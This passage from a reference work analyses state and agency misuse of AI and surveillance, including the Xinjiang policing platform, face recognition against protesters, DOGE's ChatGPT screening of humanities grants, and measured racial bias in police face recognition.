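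Because the platform treats family ties as grounds for suspicion, each detention creates new suspects. A former detainee called Nur told Human Rights Watch that his relatives' identity cards had set off checkpoint alarms ever since the police took him away. The Intercept (2021) published details of a police order to investigate a chat group called "Travelers", which had more than 200 members from ethnic minorities. Many were relatives of people in detention, and the police warned in the order that such relatives tended to gather. The feedback loop in Xinjiang is more direct than in the example of Northside and Southside, where extra patrols led to more arrests, which then seemed to justify the patrols.

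Most of the rules mention neither religion nor ethnicity, and the platform monitors Han Chinese residents too. But Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the Aksu list is Uyghur. An auditor who read only the rules could therefore miss the discrimination, much of which may come from the choice of whom to search for and detain.

### China's justification

The Chinese government says the camps were vocational training centres that prevented terrorism. Its embassy in London told the Guardian that there had been thousands of terrorist incidents in Xinjiang between the 1990s and 2016, but none in the three years since the measures began. The embassy also called the leaked documents "pure fabrication", but specialists who examined them for ICIJ judged them genuine. Human Rights Watch checked the Aksu list separately, partly by asking Uyghurs abroad, who recognised 18 close relatives on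 it.

Rioters killed nearly 200 people in the regional capital, Urumqi, in 2009, and attackers killed dozens more in several Chinese cities from 2013. By interning a large part of the population, the government may well have caught some people who would have carried out attacks. Outsiders cannot check this, because China tightly controls information about violence in the region. But counter-terrorism does not explain why police needed to detain Ms. T, or people who had merely gone to Kashgar or had "complex social ties".

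The UN human rights office found a pattern of large-scale arbitrary detention from at least 2017 to 2019 (OHCHR, 2022). It also found that officials chose people for the camps largely on the basis of ethnic, religious and cultural identity and expression. China replied that the assessment "distorts China's laws and policies" (WorldECR, 2022). The government says that the centres have closed, but the UN office could not confirm this. In August 2024 the office still said that "many problematic laws and policies remain in place" (WorldECR, *UN OHCHR on China*, 2024). The platform may also have spread. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that CETC built one in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, which has China's highest concentration of Hui Muslims.

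### Why false positives cost the operator little

Let p be the probability that a flagged person is a terrorist, B what the police gain by detaining a terrorist, and C what they lose by detaining someone who is not one. Detaining a flagged person is worthwhile for them if pB > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (B + C). If the police consider B and C equal, detention is worthwhile only when the person is more likely than not to be a terrorist. If they consider C a two-thousandth of B, it is worthwhile whenever the chance is more than 0.05%.

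Lawyers, judges and newspapers raise C, as they did in the cases involving the Fargo police and the Australian government. In Xinjiang, Human Rights Watch found no sign that courts or prosecutors had approved the detentions, so C was probably very low.

*Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017) reports that the platform screened 1,869,310 Uyghur users of a file-sharing app and picked out 40,557 with "harmful" tags. It identifies 32 of them, about 0.08%, as members of terrorist organisations, which suggests that the share of real threats among the people flagged may have been low. The bulletin told officials to check everyone flagged and to put anyone they could not clear of suspicion in "concentrated training". Like the benefit claimants in Australia, these people were presumed guilty until cleared, but they stood to lose their freedom.

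C can even be negative if the government wants Uyghurs to be afraid, because detaining an innocent person then has some value to it. In that case, no probability of guilt is too low for the government to detain someone. The government may also not consider many of these people false positives. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told ICIJ that the platform's purpose was to screen a whole population for beliefs and behaviour the government distrusts, including a strong attachment to Islam. Flagging a woman who talked to her sister abroad served that purpose.

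Staff time and camp space do limit a state that uses AI for repression. An official told Human Rights Watch that his area had arrest quotas, so he and his colleagues eventually arrested drunkards and "people who are lazy" and accused them of extremism. When the centres filled up, the authorities built more. The same official said he asked people leading questions, such as whether they had been working in the fields, to close cases quickly. These careless checks sometimes spared people a more diligent officer would have reported.

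Vague criteria help an operator who has to fill quotas, because some rule will fit almost anyone. They also make people police themselves. Nurmuhemmet, a former resident, said that people did not know which apps or websites counted as unlawful. Many others told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to relatives or neighbours. People can comply with a known ban on WhatsApp by deleting it, but when they do not know what is forbidden, they have to avoid anything that might be. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ICIJ that the uncertainty was deliberate, so that "you don't know when you're not OK". The interviews make the effect clear, but the intention is harder to establish because officials also write vague rules when they are afraid of missing someone.

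### Face recognition at protests

In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist whose prosecution had caused a public outcry. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel. By his account, they identified him with face recognition, collected recordings from the stations he had passed through, and used live face recognition to find and arrest him several days later. They arrested the right man, unlike the police who arrested Robert Dillon, and a court convicted Glukhin of failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration.

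According to the facts set out in *Glukhin v. Russia*, Moscow had connected more than 3,000 cameras to a live face recognition system by September 2017 and installed such cameras in the underground the following spring. Russian law did not require police to record their face searches, so Glukhin could not easily prove his account. The European Court of Human Rights accepted it, partly because the government offered no other explanation of how officers had identified him so quickly.

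In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in July 2023 that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. It found no "pressing social need" for what the police had done and warned that using face recognition against peaceful protesters could deter others from protesting. The Court also required detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, especially for live face recognition. Cocito (2024) points out that the judges called the technology highly intrusive but did not hold that it always violates human rights. The ruling could do little to change practice in Moscow because Russia had already left the European Convention on Human Rights.

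In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned assemblies that break the country's law against showing homosexuality to minors, which in practice meant Pride marches. The new law let police use face recognition to identify people who attended, and set fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Suppose 10,000 people join a banned march and police have enough officers to stop 100 of them. Each marcher has a 1% chance of a €500 fine, an expected cost of €5. If police can use cameras to identify 6,000 marchers afterwards, the expected cost rises to €300 with no extra officers.

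The threat of fines did not keep people away from Budapest Pride that June. The mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a city event after police had banned it, and by most estimates at least 100,000 people came. In July police said they would not take action against attendees, but prosecutors charged the mayor in January 2026. Face recognition makes it much easier to identify people in a crowd, but it does not reduce the political risk of fining 100,000 people less than a year before an election.

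### A test for authoritarian use

Hungary and Russia both used a law against assemblies to justify face searches, so the existence of a law does not settle whether a use is repressive. The British charity Privacy International proposes a broader test in its *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (2026). It calls a use authoritarian if it results in any of the following:

- a systematic undermining of democratic principles;
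- an erosion of the rule of law;
- significant social and political control;
- the normalisation of surveillance, particularly of people already at risk.

Privacy International found such uses in democracies as well as dictatorships. Its examples of face recognition come from protests and from Brazil, Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, and the United Kingdom. It also covers spyware, which secretly takes information from a person's phone, with examples from Poland, Greece, Egypt, El Salvador and Mexico.

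Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app, is a harder case. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use it to photograph people in the street and search government records for their names and immigration status. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025. According to an internal document the site later published, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE had told the committee that agents could trust a match over a birth certificate. ICE's parent agency, the Department of Homeland Security, defends the app as a lawful way to check identity and immigration status, and says it has a deliberately high matching threshold and searches only limited immigration records.

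The app easily meets the last criterion, since it makes scanning strangers' faces a routine part of street patrols. If agents do trust a match over a birth certificate, the app probably erodes the rule of law too, because a citizen it misidentifies cannot prove the mistake on the spot. Whether it meets the other two criteria depends on whom agents scan. Checking the immigration status of someone they have lawful grounds to stop is ordinary enforcement. Scanning people because they are protesting or filming an arrest is political control, and people in Minneapolis and elsewhere reported in early 2026 that agents had done this.

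Privacy International requires only one of the four results, so the app would qualify as authoritarian even if agents never scanned a protester. This test seems too broad for deciding whether a government is deliberately repressing people, because it depends mainly on results, and a careless agency can also erode the rule of law, as the Robodebt officials did. Showing repressive use would require evidence that the agency targeted people for their identity, beliefs or lawful dissent. The best evidence would be records of whom agents scanned and why, but outsiders rarely see them.

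### What language models add

Cameras and checkpoints record where people go and whom they meet, but somebody still has to read what people write. Language models can read and summarise posts in many languages, which could remove much of the work that overwhelmed officials in Xinjiang. So far, most of the evidence that governments want this comes from AI companies' threat reports, which describe accounts the companies have closed for abuse.

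OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts, probably run from China, that had used ChatGPT to help debug a social media monitoring tool and write its sales material. The sales material described the tool as a way to find discussion of protests in Western countries and report it to the Chinese authorities. The tool itself appeared to run on other companies' models, including one that anyone can download.

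In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning more accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help writing a proposal for a system that would compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people with police records. Another had asked for promotional material for a tool to scan foreign social media for political, ethnic and religious content. OpenAI found no evidence that either user had run such a system on its models. When users asked the model to identify critics of the government, it gave only public information.

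A February 2026 report described a user account that OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI's model refused to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user later asked it to help edit progress reports. These described a large operation that used fake accounts and Chinese AI models to harass dissidents abroad.

In all three reports, the model mostly helped with paperwork. A fluent proposal is useful to a contractor, but it does not give anyone a working surveillance system. The reports are probably not representative of how governments use language models, because a company can only see what its own customers do. A security ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own computers will not appear in any threat report, and it has the most to gain from secrecy.

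### Whether surveillance AI works for rulers

A government may buy a lot of surveillance technology and gain little control from it. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested whether China's purchases had worked. They collected 9,267 reported incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news events. They also collected almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified those for face recognition AI.

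Local governments bought significantly more face recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. They also bought more high-resolution cameras, which the software needs. This is good evidence that officials saw the technology as a way to control unrest. It also makes the technology's effect difficult to measure, because if places with more unrest buy the most AI, a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused the unrest.

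The economists got around this problem by using the weather. People are more likely to protest on a fine day than in heavy rain, and police purchases do not affect the weather. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that good weather raises the chance of a protest from 10% to 14% in a city with little face recognition, but only from 10% to 11% in a city with a lot. The difference would suggest that the technology is discouraging protests. The study found this pattern, with good weather increasing unrest by less where local governments had already invested more in face recognition.

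The contracts also helped the companies that won them. In the two years after its first government contract, a company produced about 49% more software products, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. The economists conclude that AI and autocracy can reinforce each other, because unrest leads to contracts that pay for better technology, which then suppresses unrest.

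The weather comparison is clever, but it leaves some doubt. News reports are an imperfect measure of unrest in a country that censors its press, and cities that invest in face recognition may also hire more police or get better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and his co-authors checked for other explanations, such as differences in wealth, but could not assign face recognition to cities at random.

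Even if surveillance does reduce local protests, that does not guarantee that a regime will last. Rulers learn from protests what people are angry about, so a government that prevents them may learn of a serious grievance too late. Surveillance also does little to protect a leader from rivals in the army or the ruling party, who may control the cameras. But a ruler who can automatically identify protesters needs fewer loyal officers, and authoritarian governments often fall when officers refuse orders.

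In November 2022, protests against COVID-19 lockdowns broke out in Urumqi after a deadly apartment fire and spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Police used phone data to trace some of the participants. The government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks. By most accounts the protesters in Urumqi were mainly Han Chinese, and few Uyghurs dared to join them.

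## Cases where carelessness and intent mix

The official in Xinjiang who asked leading questions to close cases quickly did careless work for a deliberate programme. A careless deployment can also become deliberate when people who meant no harm find out what their system is doing and leave it running, as happened with Robodebt after the warnings of 2017.

Carelessness and intent can also come from different organisations, as when one collects more data than it needs or protects it badly, and another later uses that data against the people in it. In other cases, someone with a deliberate aim chooses a crude method, perhaps because harming a few extra people does not bother them. The best documented example is the cancellation of humanities grants in the United States, because a court obtained the spreadsheets, the emails and the exact prompt.

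### How two DOGE staff chose the grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and public education in subjects such as history and philosophy. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants that the agency had awarded, worth over $100 million. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (May 2026), Judge Colleen McMahon called the cancellations the largest mass termination in the agency's history and described in detail how they happened.

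In January 2025 President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. For each grant awarded since President Biden took office, NEH staff rated the connection to DEI and related topics as high, medium, low or not applicable. Then DOGE, whose script had sorted the veterans' contracts, sent in Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh. Both were in their twenties and had never worked in government or reviewed a humanities project. Before they first met the agency's leaders, Fox searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and made lists headed "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

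Fox next looked for reasons to cancel the grants that staff had marked as not applicable. He pasted each grant's description, a short summary from a spreadsheet, into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told it to answer yes or no, with a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications. Normally, expert panels, staff and an advisory council reviewed proposals before the agency's head approved them.

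With "at all" in the question, yes was the easy answer, since almost any humanities project has something to do with culture or identity. ChatGPT's yeses included:

- a museum of ornamental metalwork in Memphis, for promoting "understanding and inclusivity in the field";
- a project to digitise tapes of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979, for sharing cultural heritage;
- the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York;
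- an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome;
- a history of how the plastics industry won over city officials;
- a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs.

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred which answers Fox wanted and supplied them. That may explain some of the odder answers, but ChatGPT did not answer yes for every project. It answered no for war-themed reading groups for veterans, serving troops and other people in West Texas, because the project "focuses on veterans", but yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans. The model seems to have treated the mention of an ethnic group as enough for a yes, which is a reasonable guess at what DEI means to someone who refuses to define it.

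Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare any project whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh later testified that he and Fox both rejected the request. Fox sent the cancellation notices from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, many for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

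### Whose classification it was

McMahon ruled for the grant holders on 7 May 2026. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by penalising people for views it associated with DEI and for their perceived association with the Biden administration. She also found that it had discriminated by race, sex, religion and other protected characteristics, and that DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants.

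The government did not deny choosing grants because of DEI. It argued that a new administration may pursue its own priorities and need not subsidise every kind of speech. McMahon accepted that as a general principle, but pointed out that Congress had never barred the NEH from funding such work and had told the agency to support projects on minority and tribal cultures.

The government also suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine Jones, who excused her behaviour with "The devil made me do it", and held that when a government adopts an AI system's classifications in an official action, they become its own. DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and decided what a yes would mean, and Fox had copied the answers into his lists word for word. Fox called the answers an "intermediary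 step", but the government could not identify one case in which he had disagreed with ChatGPT's reason and kept the grant. He also defended some of the answers under oath, testifying that ChatGPT was right to flag a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust because the film focused on Jewish culture and on women's voices.

That seems plainly right on these facts, since ChatGPT gave Fox roughly what he had asked for. The excuse would have been better if he had asked for grants with overdue financial reports and ChatGPT had instead picked out the ones about Black history. An agency that used such a list without reading it would still be responsible for the result, but it would look careless rather than hostile.

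Political scientist John Vile wrote in the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that McMahon's ruling on ChatGPT could well set a precedent for other AI cases. The ruling will carry more weight if it survives on appeal. The government appealed to the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes the question on appeal as whether the cancellations violated the right to equal protection.

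The agency has begun to restore grants. In July, ACLS, the federation of scholarly societies that brought one of the two lawsuits, told grant holders to keep filing their reinstatement papers because the government still had to comply during the appeal. McMahon's order voids the cancellation notices but does not require immediate payment. In November 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear a dispute over cancelled research grants at the University of California, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*, but that refusal did not settle the legal question.

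### What a better prompt would have changed

More careful use of ChatGPT would have helped the metalwork museum, but it would not have made the cancellations lawful. Fox could have defined DEI, given ChatGPT the full applications and tested it on a sample that experts had already sorted.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 grants, and 300 of them promote DEI under a careful definition. A vague prompt flags 270 of the 300, plus 400 others. A perfect prompt flags those 300 and no others. The better prompt saves 400 grants, but 300 people still lose their funding because of the views in their work, including 30 whom the vague prompt would have missed.

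The real list contained many grants of this kind. One would have paid for an anthology of Holocaust stories by Soviet Jewish writers. Another supported research into deaths at the boarding schools where the US government sent Native American children. McMahon accepted that such projects had some logical connection to themes the administration disliked, so a careful reader with the same instructions would probably have flagged them too. Congress had told the NEH to fund work on minority cultures, so a more accurate filter would have been better at flagging the projects Congress wanted funded.

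The misclassified grants also counted as violations. McMahon wrote that a label's accuracy did not matter, because DOGE had acted on what it perceived. She cited *Heffernan v. City of Paterson*, a 2016 Supreme Court case about a police officer whose superiors demoted him because they thought he was supporting a candidate for mayor. He had only been collecting a campaign sign for his mother, and the Court held that he could sue anyway. By the same reasoning, the people with the Boston Pops tapes could complain that the government had punished them for a view they had never expressed.

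A better prompt also would not have given DOGE authority over the grants or stopped it from cancelling roughly 400 that had no DEI label. McMahon found that DOGE cancelled those because they dated from the Biden years, a criterion that does not require AI.

The agency could lawfully have checked whether each recipient was keeping to the terms of its grant by reading the recipient's financial and project reports. It could also have set new priorities for future awards, within the limits of the statute. A language model might have been useful for either task.

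According to McMahon's findings, this was deliberate misuse with a careless method. It also meets the definition of repressive use, since the government was punishing people for their perceived beliefs. Losing a grant is, however, a far milder punishment than detention in Xinjiang. If the Second Circuit reverses her findings on viewpoint and discrimination, this description will need revising.

### Records that outlive their purpose

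Fox and Cavanaugh built their list for the purpose they used it for. Data can also become dangerous when it changes hands.

The United States and its allies spent years collecting fingerprints, iris scans and photographs in Afghanistan to identify insurgents and to stop commanders from drawing pay for soldiers who did not exist. In August 2021, just after the Taliban took power, Eileen Guo and Hikmat Noori reported in *MIT Technology Review* that the Afghan army and police payroll system held about half a million records. Each record had at least 40 pieces of information, including the names of relatives and of the elders who had vouched for the recruit, and the system had no rule for deleting any of it. The Intercept reported the same month that the Taliban had also seized American handheld devices for scanning eyes and fingerprints.

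Much less is known about what the Taliban did with all this. Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that the Taliban controlled several biometric systems, and a former commander told its researchers that his captors had scanned his eyes and taken his fingerprints. The UN mission in Afghanistan recorded at least 218 killings of former officials and members of the security forces between August 2021 and June 2023. But the Taliban could also find people through paper files, informants and neighbours with grudges, and public evidence does not establish how many of the victims, if any, they found through biometric records.

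The danger was foreseeable, however. In 2016 Taliban fighters stopped buses near Kunduz and killed about a dozen passengers, and witnesses said the fighters had used some kind of fingerprint scanner to look for soldiers. Some data was also stored on the scanners themselves. In 2022 German security researchers bought used American military scanners on eBay and found the unencrypted records of 2,632 people, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq, on one of them. The people who designed these systems did not want a list of their allies to reach the Taliban, but they were careless about what would happen if their side lost the war.

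In the United States, immigration authorities obtained tax records in a similar way. Many immigrants without legal status file tax returns, and for years the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) assured them that it would keep their information confidential. Federal law lets the IRS disclose some information for criminal investigations, but the requesting agency must supply the person's name and address. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to share information with the Department of Homeland Security on these terms. The department's immigration enforcement agency, ICE, then asked for the current addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS handed over about 47,000.

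The courts have split over this, partly because they were judging different things. In May 2025 Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the agreement as written, under which the IRS would check each request, and an appeals court upheld her refusal in February 2026. In a separate case, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly looked at what the IRS had actually done and halted the sharing in November 2025. She wrote the following February that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times by releasing addresses to ICE when ICE had not properly supplied the addresses the law required it to provide.

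The IRS was careless in releasing these records, not in collecting them, since people have to file tax returns. It released about nine in ten of the addresses without the information that was supposed to justify each disclosure. ICE intended to use the addresses to find people, whether or not the IRS had checked the requests. Enforcing immigration law is not in itself repression, but the taxpayers had given their addresses for another purpose and could not take them back.

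### Two questions for sorting cases

Two questions help to sort mixed cases. They are this reference's own reasoning and not a legal test.

1. Would correcting the error remove the harm? An error here means that the system picks out someone who does not fit the description the operator is acting on, such as "overpaid" or "the man who robbed the bank".
2. Would the operator stop on learning of the harm?

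| Case | Would correcting the error remove the harm? | Would the operator stop? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Dillon's arrest | Yes | Probably, since prosecutors dropped the case within weeks | Careless |
| Robodebt in 2015 | Yes, for nearly all the unlawful debts | Unclear, because officials disagreed about whether it was legal | Careless, at least for some of them |
| Robodebt after the 2017 warnings | Yes, as before | No, it ran for more than two years longer | Careless in origin, then knowing |
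| Humanities grants | Only for the wrongly flagged projects | No, Fox and Cavanaugh rejected McDonald's objections | Deliberate, with a careless method |
| Xinjiang platform | No, accurate flags would still lead to detention | No, officials pursued the people they had not yet detained | Deliberate |

The Robodebt rows show why one question is not enough. The arithmetic was just as wrong in 2018 as in 2015, and the same correction would have fixed it. The two years differed in what officials had heard and what they did about it.

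Both questions can only be answered for a specific operator. In the case of the Afghan records, the Americans who built the payroll system would presumably have wanted to prevent the harm, but a Taliban commander looking for former soldiers would not. Their answers differ, so a single verdict on the database would be meaningless.

### Why the answers are hard to get

The question about stopping can often be answered without guessing at anyone's character, by watching what the operator does after someone reports the harm and records the date. In the humanities case, McDonald's email of 1 April serves as that dated report. A large agency may intend to stop and still take months, so its actions in the meantime, such as suspending collection of disputed debts, are a better guide to its intent than how fast it finishes.

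Outsiders may never see the warning, though. The government first gave McMahon's court 27 documents about the cancellations, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more only after she ordered it to. Fox and Cavanaugh had also used Signal, a messaging app, with auto-delete turned on. McMahon refused the plaintiffs' request for sanctions, partly because they had won without the messages. She also found no proof that anyone had lost the messages to keep them out of the lawsuit. The rule she was applying required that intention, so losing them negligently or even knowingly was not enough. If a judge with sworn testimony and thousands of documents could not establish it, a journalist or an auditor will often be unable to.

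People within an organisation can also want different things. McDonald would have spared some of the grants, and other NEH officials told grant holders that DOGE had made the decision, so it would be wrong to call the NEH as a whole hostile to the work it had funded. It is more sensible to ask about the intent of whoever had the power to stop the terminations. In April 2025 that was Fox and Cavanaugh, regardless of whose name was on the letters.

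An official who intends harm has good reason to make it look like a mistake. A crude tool helps because its absurd results draw all the attention. Suppose a government in DOGE's position had apologised for cancelling the Boston Pops and metalwork grants, restored them and blamed the software. It would have seemed to be correcting its errors while the grants it disliked stayed cancelled. Checking who benefits from a correction can therefore help reveal intent. If the operator reverses only the harm to people it had nothing against, the remaining harm was probably deliberate.

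The stated purpose can mislead in the same way. Judged by China's stated aim of catching terrorists, most of the Xinjiang platform's flags were errors, but the people it flagged fitted the descriptions officials actually used. When the official description differs from the one in use, the first question should be based on the one in use.

### Wilful blindness

The law partly addresses deliberate ignorance through the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which a court can treat someone who chose to avoid learning a fact as if they had known it. The Model Penal Code has a similar rule, which counts awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of it.

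Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a person is willfully blind to a fact if they believe it is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a French company's deep fryer, using one bought outside the United States that had no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. He found no problem, but the Court held that his answer did not protect the manufacturer from liability.

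An agency could do the same with an AI system. A benefits manager might see that most of the first 50 debts in an audit are false, cancel the audit, and later tell parliament that she has no evidence of a problem. She would meet both requirements, because she believed that something was probably wrong and acted to avoid finding out. A manager who never thought of commissioning an audit is at most negligent or reckless, because the doctrine does not cover a simple lack of curiosity.

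Fox falls somewhere between these two managers. He did not know how ChatGPT interpreted DEI, and he testified that he did nothing to make sure its interpretation would not discriminate by race. Failing to ask is different from taking steps to avoid an answer. The doctrine is not needed in McMahon's case, because he openly chose the criterion and then endorsed the results.

Wilful blindness can show that an official knew innocent people would suffer, but not that the official wanted them to, so it does not help where the law requires a purpose. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting in *Global-Tech*, wrote that wilful blindness is not even knowledge, and that judges should not broaden a statute by analogy.

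The doctrine works worst when knowledge is spread across several people. A technician may know the error rate, a lawyer may know that the rule is doubtful, and a minister may know only the savings, yet none of them has avoided learning anything. In a 1987 case about unreported cash withdrawals, a US appeals court let a jury add together what different employees of the Bank of New England knew. Courts have been much more reluctant to establish intent by combining what several people each innocently intended.

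## What evaluations can show about each kind of harm

Testing an AI system can catch many careless errors before they hurt anyone. It also removes an official's excuse that nobody knew the system was wrong. Testing is much less useful against a government that means to do harm, which can use the results to make its system work better.

### Who benefits from better accuracy

Suppose a government screens 1,000,000 people to find 1,000 of them. Its old system detects 50% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. A new system detects 95% and wrongly flags 0.1%.

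| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Sought people flagged | 500 | 950 |
| Other people flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| All people flagged | 10,490 | 1,949 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 4.8% | 48.7% |

If the 1,000 are fraudsters, the new system is better because it catches nearly twice as many of them and cuts wrongful flags by 90%. But if they are dissidents, the higher detection rate exposes 450 more of them to arrest, even though the system flags far fewer people in total.

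If the police act on every flag, the new system spares 8,991 bystanders, which is a real benefit to those people. But the police may not have the staff to do that, and then the new system may not do less harm overall. If they can detain only 2,000 people and pick them at random from the old system's list, they will detain about 95 dissidents. With the new system, they can detain everyone on the list, including all 950 dissidents, about ten times as many.

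The table also leaves out how a government's behaviour changes once it trusts a system. Few officials would defend a tool whose flags are wrong 19 times out of 20, but one whose flags are right half the time is easier to extend to more people. If the government now screens ten million people and is looking for the same share of them, the new system will wrongly flag 9,990 people, as many as the old one did. It will also flag 9,500 of the people the government is looking for, up from 500.

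An evaluator who measured only detection and false positives would give the fraud office and the secret police identical reports.

### Face recognition errors by group

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. To compare demographic groups, it searches 858,098 visa-style photographs against a gallery of 727,975 pictures taken at borders. It has no records of ethnicity, so it uses region of birth instead.

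According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), false positives in face recognition differ between groups much more than missed matches do. They are generally more common for African and Asian faces, for women, and for old and very young people. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery produced a false positive about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Part of the 200-fold gap arose because the gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which created more chances for a false positive.

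A false match rate that is tiny when comparing two photographs can produce frequent errors when searching a large gallery. NIST gives a hypothetical example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The algorithm falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never matches a woman with a man. A search for a woman who is not in the gallery involves 20,000 chances of a one-in-100,000 error, so it returns a false match about 20% of the time (18% by the exact formula). The figure for a man is 0.8%, even though the gallery contains four times as many men.

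False positives and missed matches also have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that missed matches depend strongly on image quality, for example when poor lighting leaves a dark-skinned face underexposed. A better camera can help. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, and one possible cause is that the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group.

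Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use to search the Police National Database. It recruited 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and mixed their pictures with about 180,000 police custody photographs. The table gives results from the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). A false positive is a search for someone not in the gallery that still returned a face above the threshold.

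| Threshold | Correct person found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

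There is no single answer to whether this software is biased, because the gap between racial groups depends on the match threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. At 0.80, it found almost everyone, but a search for a Black woman was about 100 times as likely to return a stranger as a search for a white woman.

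Police forces briefly used a higher threshold. Documents quoted in Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* record that this greatly reduced the bias, but also that forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". They had a real reason to want a longer list of possible matches, since a blurred picture of the right person may score poorly. But officials who have seen these figures and still choose a lower threshold are knowingly accepting the disparity, which goes beyond negligence.

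In December 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The police were also using a 2020 version of the software, which the supplier had since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

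The Home Office plans to replace it with an algorithm from another company, Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), that algorithm made no errors with the same volunteers when the threshold was within a certain range. Differences reappeared outside that range. At a much stricter setting, for instance, it found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. A better algorithm can therefore remove most of the trade-off between finding suspects and avoiding false matches, if the police set the threshold properly.

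### Why police results differ from laboratory results

Software that makes no errors on 401 volunteers could still have an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.7%, if it tends to get all of one person's photographs right or all of them wrong. Police also use the software in much harder conditions.

The volunteers' faces were large and mostly well posed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. A suspect's face in security camera footage may be only 30 pixels wide. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, showed that such small images can produce high similarity scores between strangers, and that a face turned to one side raises both kinds of error. Some critics argue that NIST's own photographs are also unrealistically good. NIST acknowledges that it cannot reproduce every kind of bad picture, but says the differences in false positives appear even with good ones.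 Poor quality may widen or narrow these differences, depending on the algorithm, and nobody has fully measured this yet.

False positives can also become more common as the database grows. The Police National Database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. That is about 92 times the size of the test gallery. If every comparison has the same small chance of producing a false match, a false positive rate of 0.2% in the test would become about 17% in the full database. The true figure could be lower, because some algorithms' false positive rates stay fairly steady as the gallery grows, but police cannot assume that this is true of theirs.

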